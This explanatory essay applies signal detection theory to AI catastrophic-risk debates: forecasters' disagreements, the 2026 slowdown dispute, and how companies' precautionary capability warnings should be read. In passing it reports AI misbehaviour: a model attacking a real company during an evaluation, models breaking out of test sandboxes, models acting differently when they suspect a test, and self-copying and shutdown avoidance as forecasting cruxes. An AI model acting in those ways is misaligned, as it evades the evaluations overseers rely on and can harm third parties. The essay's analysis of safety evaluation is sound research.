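The difference between a 1% and a 25% chance of disaster could still affect how much they were willing to give up. If a measure is certain to prevent the disaster, a 25% chance justifies giving up 25 times as much as a 1% chance does. The two probabilities lead to the same policy only when the available measures require so little sacrifice that they are worthwhile at 1%, or so much that they aren't worthwhile even at 25%. The sceptic didn't specify the measures, and we can't tell from a few comments what the other sceptics would support.

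After the project, the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics named precaution as one of the best arguments for concern much more often than the concerned group did. One sceptic, called Claire in the report, had put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. She wrote that people should prepare for the absolute worst because nobody knows what advanced AI could do. This is an argument for a low threshold rather than a high probability. But Claire was describing a strong argument from the other side and may not have fully accepted it. An ordinary calculation would justify a precaution at her probability only if a miss were a billion times as bad as a false alarm.

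The figure to compare with p* is the chance of catastrophe without a particular measure, and the participants weren't estimating that either. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited growing political attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt seemed more likely than before. Since the lower estimate partly assumes a slowdown, it doesn't imply that a slowdown is only half as worthwhile.

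Similarly, some sceptics gave low probabilities because they expected people to respond to danger. The sceptics' median chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other reason, was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. But these expectations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the sceptics' median of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. Even if the concerned group expected no precautions, the sceptics would have to expect precautions to eliminate 99.4% of the danger.

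### Evidence that would bring them closer

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. From about 250 ideas, the organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

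Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the pair for whom its value was at the median.

| | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

They gave the discovery a pooled probability of about 22%, so on average they expected the gap to shrink by about 5%, to 21.5 points (the published figures average 21.7). They expected to move closer mainly because Yael would become less worried if METR found nothing.

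The answer would be of little use for most decisions. Whatever METR found, Blake's estimate would stay below any threshold between 0.22% and 19.4%, and Yael's would stay above it. The median sceptic's estimate would change more than Blake's: it would be 1.0% if METR found these abilities and 0.1% if it didn't. This increase does little to close a gap of more than 20 percentage points, but it could lead the sceptic to support a measure with a threshold of 0.5%. A question that does little to reduce disagreement about probability can therefore still be worth answering for someone with a low threshold.

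The participants also disagreed about what the evidence meant. Ten of the 22 thought that a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. In signal detection terms, they disagreed about whether the likelihood ratio was above or below 1.

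The two groups also started from different priors. The sceptics tended to reason from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from how often more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups were asked how they would react if several leading researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) halved their probabilities of catastrophe. The concerned group said they would become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their estimates at all.

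These differences explain much of the gap in probability without any difference in values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, covering existential risk, jobs and human relationships. It concludes that optimists and pessimists in the public debate also disagree mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals, and it interprets the adversarial collaboration the same way.

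However, a disagreement about facts can still be a disagreement about thresholds. For instance, two people may disagree about when to call for a pause because only one of them expects developers to evade it. The adversarial collaboration isn't strong evidence about morals either, because its cruxes were about what would happen rather than what people should do.

Rosenberg and colleagues warn against treating participants' answers to the cruxes as judgements about what the events themselves would cause, such as whether a policy would work. Most participants seem to have considered what else would be true in a world where the event happened. For example, the organisers asked how a six-month pause would affect participants' estimates. Someone might think that a pause reduces risk, but that governments would agree to one only after a frightening accident. That person's estimate could go up in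 response to a pause, even though they think it helps.

### What a survey would have to ask

Surveys find that AI experts differ widely on the probability of catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. Field also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risks.

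These figures don't show how many experts would support a particular measure. In May 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But it included no probability or specific measure, so both someone with Yampolskiy's 99% estimate and the sceptic who considered 1% a high risk could sign it.

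A survey could separate probabilities from thresholds by asking people how likely they think catastrophe is without a particular measure, and whether they would support that measure. If everyone had the same threshold, support would jump from 0% to 100% at that threshold, whereas it would rise gradually if thresholds varied. As long as people's thresholds are unrelated to their probabilities, the share of supporters among people who give a particular probability is the share of all respondents whose threshold is below it.

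Suppose a survey asks 300 people about a halt and gets these answers.

| Stated probability | Support the halt | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 70 |
| 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 70 | 30 |

Thresholds would then vary widely, with about 30% of people having one below 1% and another 30% having one above 50%. A randomly chosen supporter would state a higher probability than a randomly chosen opponent about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is an AUC for using the stated probability to predict support rather than danger.

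In the adversarial collaboration, the equivalent figure for predicting which group a person belonged to was 1, because the groups' final probability ranges didn't overlap. The organisers had formed the groups by probability, so this figure isn't evidence about support for any policy. A real survey could also overstate the influence of probability if people chose a policy first and then gave a probability to justify it. Asking about several measures would help, since someone who consistently follows p* should support cheap, effective measures at lower probabilities than expensive, unreliable ones.

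### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger observes that policy debates often assume AI risks are large enough to matter, but that people rarely say what probability they start from. This makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about probabilities or thresholds. One example is the dispute in September 2026 over Dario Amodei's proposal that AI companies and governments coordinate to slow development while they introduce more safety measures. According to AP's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported slowing down, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought each company should decide for itself.

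Amodei's published reasons concern how likely disaster is, the risks of slowing down, and whether a measure would work. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports that in January he called disaster plausible but not inevitable, because AI is unpredictable. He also wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, which makes slowing down risky. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can act.

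That complaint bears on efficacy, because a measure may do less good if it starts too late. Suppose a rule would prevent 80% of catastrophes if governments began work on it now, but only 20% if they waited three years. If the rule's cost and the harm from a catastrophe stay the same, the delay quadruples its threshold, so a rule worth adopting now at a 5% probability of catastrophe would then require a probability of 20%. People who wait for stronger evidence may therefore get it and find it still too weak to justify the rule.

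Zuckerberg's main argument can be about either probability or efficacy. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg thinks companies already have good reasons to make AI safe, since users don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. He may mean that catastrophe is unlikely, or that it would be likely if companies were careless but an agreement would add little to the care they already take. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Zuckerberg thinks market forces and competition will push companies towards safety, which fits either reading.

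On either interpretation, the argument is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could certainly prevent a disaster by accepting a delay that costs $10 billion. If the disaster would do $50 trillion of damage, the delay is worthwhile for the world when the chance of disaster is above 0.02%. But a company that considers only its own losses should wait only if the chance is above 1%, even if the courts would make it pay everything it has. Between those figures, the company has an incentive to go ahead even though everyone else would be better off if it waited.

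Competition can widen this gap. If the delay let rivals take customers and so cost the company $50 billion, the company's threshold would rise to 5%. A coordinated slowdown could reduce that cost because the rivals would wait too. Zuckerberg replies that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do so. This shows that one company accepted one delay, but not that every company would accept a longer one when a rival was about to overtake it. A delay also doesn't guarantee safety. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that in early August, Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an evaluation.

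The same article quotes an August essay in which Zuckerberg warned that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead. This is compatible with his willingness to delay Muse for several months, because other American companies can continue while Meta waits, whereas a national policy could hold them all back. Amodei's reason for moving quickly is similar, so the two men agree that falling behind would be harmful. They may disagree about how harmful it would be, or about whether companies and governments could coordinate well enough to avoid it.

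Punto Informatico summarises Donald Trump's objection as the claim that a slowdown would be a gift to China. He could mean that it would harm the United States or that it wouldn't prevent much danger. If China overtook the United States, Americans might lose wealth and military power. But if Chinese developers would build equally dangerous systems anyway, an American slowdown would do little to prevent catastrophe. Someone who expected it to prevent only 2% of catastrophes, and to do 1% as much harm as a catastrophe, would support it only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded a threshold of 50%. That person could accept Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going really badly and still oppose the slowdown.

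Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at a Salesforce event that nobody has to choose between speed and safety. If he meant that going slower doesn't make AI any safer, then a slowdown has no benefit to outweigh its drawbacks, however probable catastrophe is. He might instead have meant that developers can make AI safe at full speed, in which case he was also saying that catastrophe is unlikely.

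Opponents of a slowdown could clear up much of this by saying what would change their minds. If Trump objects only because China would continue, he should support a slowdown that China reliably joined. If Zuckerberg thinks catastrophe is likely without precautions but trusts companies to take them, evidence that companies were neglecting safety should make him more willing to support an agreement. If he thinks catastrophe is very unlikely even when companies are careless, that evidence should hardly change his position.

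## What does a precautionary warning about an AI model tell us?

AI companies now publish warnings about their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes put a model in a higher risk category because they have found it to be dangerous. At other times they have only failed to show that the model is safe, and treat it as dangerous until they can. The category can therefore mean that danger is likely or merely possible, though outsiders may assume that the company has found the model to be dangerous.

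### One detector, two rules

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, so the prior is 10%, and a company tests them all with an evaluation that has a d′ of 2 (dangerous models score two standard deviations higher than safe ones on average). Under a lenient rule, the company catches 97.7% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 50% of the safe ones. Under a strict rule, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 2.3%.

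| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 98 | 50 |
| Safe models flagged | 450 | 21 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 18% | 71% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 0.5% | 5% |

The test is equally good in both columns. An alarm doubles the odds of danger under the lenient rule and multiplies them by 22 under the strict rule. Silence divides the odds by 22 under the lenient rule and halves them under the strict rule. Someone who hears an alarm without knowing which rule was used can't tell whether the model is probably safe or probably dangerous.

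The lenient rule may still be right for a company that thinks a miss is about 67 times as bad as a false alarm, and so acts once the probability of danger reaches 1.5%. The strict rule suits a company that thinks a miss is only slightly worse than a false alarm and acts at 45%. The 18% in the table is an average over all the models that trigger the lenient alarm, and a model that barely triggers it has a 1.5% chance of being dangerous.

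About 48 dangerous models and 430 safe ones trigger the lenient alarm but not the strict one. A model in this group has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. When a company says it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous but hasn't established that it is, it is describing a model in this group. The chance stays exactly the same only because the two cutoffs are equally far from the midpoint, but a result between them is weak evidence either way.

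### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and matches them with protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At the time of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to apply a higher level if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. This made the criterion lenient, because uncertainty alone could trigger stronger protections.

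In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including filters that block some answers and tighter security against theft of the model. The relevant threshold is the ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it applied a lenient standard for raising the alarm, without having found that the model was dangerous. It said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

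A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Anthropic has strong evidence of danger in the first case and lacks strong evidence of safety in the second. Users meet the same filters in both cases, so they can't tell from the filters which case applies.

Anthropic also wanted to practise running the protections before it needed them, a reason that had little to do with how dangerous Opus 4 was. A false alarm that brings useful practice does less net harm, which lowers p* and makes the alarm still weaker evidence about the model.

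### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, on 17 July 2025, it treated the product as High but said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the product met this definition. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that they couldn't be sure of the danger but that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". This is a judgement about payoffs, so someone could agree with it and still think the model was probably harmless.

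The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But ChatGPT agent failed the hard virology questions that o3 usually fails, and experts found that it gave no significant help with designing new threats beyond what existing resources provide.

One of OpenAI's tests, on practical laboratory knowledge, shows how much a warning can depend on the cutoff. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the level that marks the top fifth of PhD experts, and none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score. A cutoff of 63% would therefore flag every model and a cutoff of 80% would flag none, so neither would distinguish ChatGPT agent from its predecessors.

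OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models were already close to the High threshold, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model over it even if each looked minor. This is a good reason for a lenient criterion, because a company that compared each model only with the one before it could keep finding small differences and never raise an alarm.

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. NTI was praising OpenAI's criterion, not the accuracy of its tests.

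OpenAI used the same formula for its next flagship, GPT-5, and kept treating later models as High in biology. A label given to every new model no longer helps tell those models apart. Applying it can still be the right policy if each model has a high enough chance of being dangerous.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI did leave some models unflagged. It judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, did not reach High, but it expected models to do so soon and was already planning and testing as though each new one could reach it. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again without definitive evidence.

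OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, describes three groups of tests, covering professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and longer operations in a simulated network. Passing all three was necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the puzzles covered only isolated skills, the web flaws were a narrow class, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

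If every model with High capability passes all three tests, the hit rate is 100%, and failing any one of them would show that a model lacks High capability. A pass on all three would be much weaker evidence, because if the prior probability of High capability is 10% and half of the models without it also pass, the probability would rise only to 18%. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability, which is the conclusion such a test can support.

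The label can change even when an individual score hardly does. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with the web tests. It scored 87% on them, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck.

### How "cannot rule out" became "meets"

OpenAI's warnings about GPT-6 Astra are more useful, because the company first warned under a lenient criterion and then reported a finding. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

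| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's wording about Astra and Critical | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | Lenient alarm from early tests |
| 18 August | "may meet" | Lenient alarm, still on preliminary evidence |
| 1 September | "now believe Astra meets" | Finding, after more tests |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based the August alarm on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. By September it had much more direct evidence. Astra had scored 100% on one set of hacking tests, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers before, so it built a new set from recently disclosed flaws. Experts also watched the model find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded from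 the investigation as a whole that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had "determined" that Astra "may have" Critical capability. The word "determined" can suggest a finding that Astra had the capability, but OpenAI had determined only that it couldn't rule this out.

In August, before the September finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security standards and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. These measures had a lower p* than cancelling the model, so a lenient alarm could justify them. OpenAI did not cancel the release after the finding. It judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

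### Later classifications

In July 2026, OpenAI was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In the card for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November, it worded its classifications more firmly, as findings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as having "determined" that both versions meet Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and that Astra, but not Sol, meets High for AI self-improvement. In biology, though, Mowshowitz reports that scores on the tests for High fell slightly, so the firmer verb doesn't seem to reflect a sudden improvement in the new model.

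Anthropic has switched back and forth between reporting a dangerous capability as a finding and saying only that it will treat a model as having one. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has "CB-1 capabilities", that is, it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic went back to saying it would "treat" the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. It had found only modest differences between the two models, so we can conclude little from the change in wording.

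The CB-2 judgement is also hard to interpret because it has no clear cutoff. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed the decision. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report in the exercise so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can see from these results that the model improved, but not how close it came to triggering an alarm.

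Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about AI research. One sign the company looks for is AI doubling the pace of its development. METR, the testing organisation, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considered the two models reasonably close. On that evidence, a company could stay silent if it had to establish a doubling before raising the alarm, but not if it had to rule one out before staying silent.

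Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If a company redraws a category, the proportion of models in it can change even if the models stay the same.

A precaution may not be based on a test. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei called the delay preventive and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. In signal detection terms, Anthropic's prior was already above its p* for a delay of that length. We can learn about Anthropic's priors and payoffs from the decision, but nothing about the model, which nobody had yet trained.

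### When a good result means little

A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something in a dangerous model. A press release could describe a clear result as "no evidence of danger" whether or not the test was sensitive. If the prior probability of danger is 10% and the criterion is at the midpoint, a clear result lowers that probability to 2.1% when d′ is 2, but only to 6.9% when d′ is 0.5. When d′ is zero, the probability stays at 10%.

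Capability tests are biased towards reassurance because they can miss what a model is able to do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better prompts, longer attempts or extra tools might bring out more abilities. Refusals can also hide abilities, so OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a model refuses 30% of questions and gets 60% of the rest right. It scores 42% if refusals count as failures and 72% if they count as successes. Counting them as successes makes the criterion for a warning more lenient, because a model can reach the same threshold with fewer correct answers.

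Other faults produce false alarms. A model with web access can look up an answer that it couldn't have worked out, so its score is higher than its reasoning alone would earn. The errors don't cancel out predictably, and a company that corrects only one of them will shift its criterion.

A more serious problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a test normally catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the chance of danger was 10% before the test, a clear result lowers it to 1.2%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the hit rate drops to 45%, and a clear result lowers the chance of danger only to 6%. Alarms are weakened less, with the chance of danger after one falling from 67% to 50%.

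Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5.2 overstepped the environment's limits in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

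Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 overstepped the limits in 3.3% of scenarios, and its output mentioned such suspicion less often, though a model can presumably detect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings. These checks help most if they don't all fail for the same reason.

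Companies' filters on released models are detectors too. In September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cyber filters a wide safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Fewer blocks could come from better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests or from a stricter criterion for blocking, so Anthropic's claim that the filters are as robust as before matters more than the 55%.

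### How much evidence to demand

The companies wrote their rules before the models existed, which partly answers an old worry that people would never agree on when to act. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that no event would make it generally acceptable to worry that AI with human-level abilities was close. He began with an experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke, but somebody reported it in only 38% of groups of three. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of groups.

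Yudkowsky's explanation was that people stay calm because the others around them look calm. He argued that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thought AI would produce warning signs like the smoke, but no shared alarm. Even leading experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming. Two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was fifty years away. If Yudkowsky was right, a society that waits for unmistakable evidence has a criterion so strict that it might never act in time.

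However, the experiment doesn't show that groups have a stricter criterion. Many of the students who stayed in the room later said they had taken the smoke for steam or something else harmless. Seeing others stay calm may have changed what these students thought was happening, rather than how much evidence they wanted before speaking up.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that real fire alarms work mainly by giving people social permission to leave, and thought they were a poor guide to the public conversation about AI. People can come to take a risk seriously as evidence and discussion build up, without a single decisive event. If she is right, a lack of agreement today doesn't mean people will stay passive until the end. Yudkowsky could reply that gradual persuasion works only if the danger grows slowly enough.

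A safety level that a company defines in advance is closer to a fire alarm than anything that existed in 2017, because the company commits to specific measures if a model crosses it. But the company chooses both the test and the criterion, and can change them.

Governments face the same choice but have no detector of their own. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on limited evidence may lead to unnecessary or ineffective measures, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, particularly if abilities improve in sudden leaps.

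An invented example shows when waiting is better than acting now. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and has a 10% chance of happening, and a measure that costs 5 units would prevent it 80% of the time if a government adopts it now. Adopting it now gives an expected loss of 7 units, including the cost of the measure, compared with 10 if the government never acts. The government could instead wait for research that will settle whether the danger is real, and adopt the measure only if it is.

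| Cost of the measure | Act now (80% effective) | Wait, then 40% effective | Wait, then 30% effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

For the cheap measure, even perfect evidence isn't worth waiting for if the delay cuts the measure's effectiveness to 30%. For the expensive one, waiting is better in both cases, and acting now is worse than never acting. Whether "we need more evidence" is a good objection therefore depends on the policy.

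People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy want to avoid rules that rest on speculation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warns that a high bar for evidence can also become an excuse for delay, as it did when tobacco and fossil-fuel companies kept asking for more research. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems, so they could benefit from a standard of proof that outsiders can't meet. The paper proposes that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models and report incidents.

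Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), defend evidence as the basis for policy but reach a similar conclusion about what to do first. They want policy to encourage testing before release, more openness from companies and protection for independent researchers. The two groups differ on how much to stress the danger of waiting, but both sets of proposals would improve d′ and not just move the criterion.

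OpenAI has since suggested putting the burden of proof on developers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan in which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. How many safe models this would hold back depends on how well the tests distinguish them from dangerous ones. With a 10% prior and a d′ of 2, a developer who must stop at a 1.5% chance of danger would hold back half of all safe models, as under the lenient rule. With a d′ of 3, the same developer would hold back only 20% of safe models and miss 1.5% of dangerous ones instead of 2.3%.

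## Does the split still work for a catastrophe that can happen only once?

A hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that were recognised as dangerous. Radiologists and weather forecasters can calculate theirs from long records of cases with known outcomes. Human extinction has no past cases, and nobody would be left to count the first one, so nobody can measure anyone's d′ for predicting it.

Using the formulas anyway gives absurd results. Suppose a forecaster considers 20 new technologies, never warns that any of them will end humanity, and turns out to be right. There were no dangerous cases, so the hit rate is zero out of zero. The usual correction, which adds half a case to each cell, makes the hit rate 50% and the false-alarm rate 2.4%. A forecaster who never gave a warning then has a d′ of about 2, the same as inspectors A and B.

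Calibration can't be checked usefully either. If one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, humanity's survival would be little evidence of whose estimate was better, because the second person gave survival a probability only 1.11 times as high as the first did (99.9% against 90%). Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar complaint from their critics, that it might take centuries to learn who is well calibrated about such risks, and that even then we would have only one "quirky single run of history".

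The threshold p* still applies to a catastrophe that can happen only once, because its formula, a/(a + b), contains no hit rate. The earlier derivation counted many similar occasions, but the same arithmetic works for a single decision if we use probabilities instead of counts. We can still ask people how likely they think extinction is and, separately, how likely it would have to be before they supported a measure. However, we can't check the first answer against a record of past outcomes.

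### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too poorly supported for governments to use. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. But they say a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster who wants the state to act must justify the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do this.

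One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases. Insurers do this with drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers they use. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

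Another way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is to calculate it from a theory. Researchers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable physics for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it to the brain, but this doesn't address whether people could control the result.

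That leaves personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from AI between 0.25% and 12%, and the middle half of superforecasters gave probabilities between almost zero and 1%. People sometimes trust forecasters who have a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone who is good at predicting elections would not convince us that aliens were about to land.

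They also argue that a good record can hide huge errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better. They conclude that nobody could detect a systematic tendency to overestimate rare risks.

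This conclusion is too strong, because the forecasters in the example answer different questions, and only 1% of the questions are about rare events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough with the Brier score. Larger errors could be detected with fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, probably none will happen. If 1% were correct, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening. Forecasters could therefore test their skill on rare events in general, but this wouldn't show that the skill extends to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about elections and aliens still holds.

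They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is also infinite, so an unsure forecaster has reason to lean towards the upper end of a range.

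The last of these isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average is 2.8%, higher than three of the four values. The logarithmic score rewards reporting that average, and it is also the right number to compare with p*, because the expected loss from a catastrophe rises in proportion to its probability. If p* is 2%, this forecaster should act. But if the forecaster gives the 10% value a weight of only one in ten and splits the rest equally among the other three, the average drops to 1.3% and the forecaster shouldn't act. The decision depends on a weight that is as hard to justify as the probability itself.

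Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they set aside arguments that forecasters might underestimate the risk. Their choice of where to put the burden is a judgement about how bad it is to restrict people without good reason, which makes it part of setting the threshold. Someone who thinks it just as bad to expose people to a risk without good reason could accept everything else in the essay but put the burden on AI developers.

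### Can evidence ever settle the number?

Other critics go further and deny that an unprecedented catastrophe has a canonical probability, meaning one that all reasonable scientific frameworks would give for the same evidence. An asteroid on course for Earth would have such a probability even if no asteroid had ever hit a planet, because each new measurement of its orbit would bring the estimates closer together.

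AI may lack such measurements. One person may expect AI systems to cooperate until they are strong enough to take over, while another expects companies and governments to keep them under control. Both expect years in which AI improves and humanity survives, so those years have a likelihood ratio of about 1. If one person began with a 30% probability of catastrophe and the other with 1%, neither has reason to change it. In signal detection terms, the evidence so far has a d′ close to zero for the question they disagree on, so what they do depends on their priors.

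Some observations may even widen their disagreement. If a new model finds thousands of software flaws, one person may see a dangerous ability and the other a useful tool for people who repair software. The participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed in this way about very fast economic growth.

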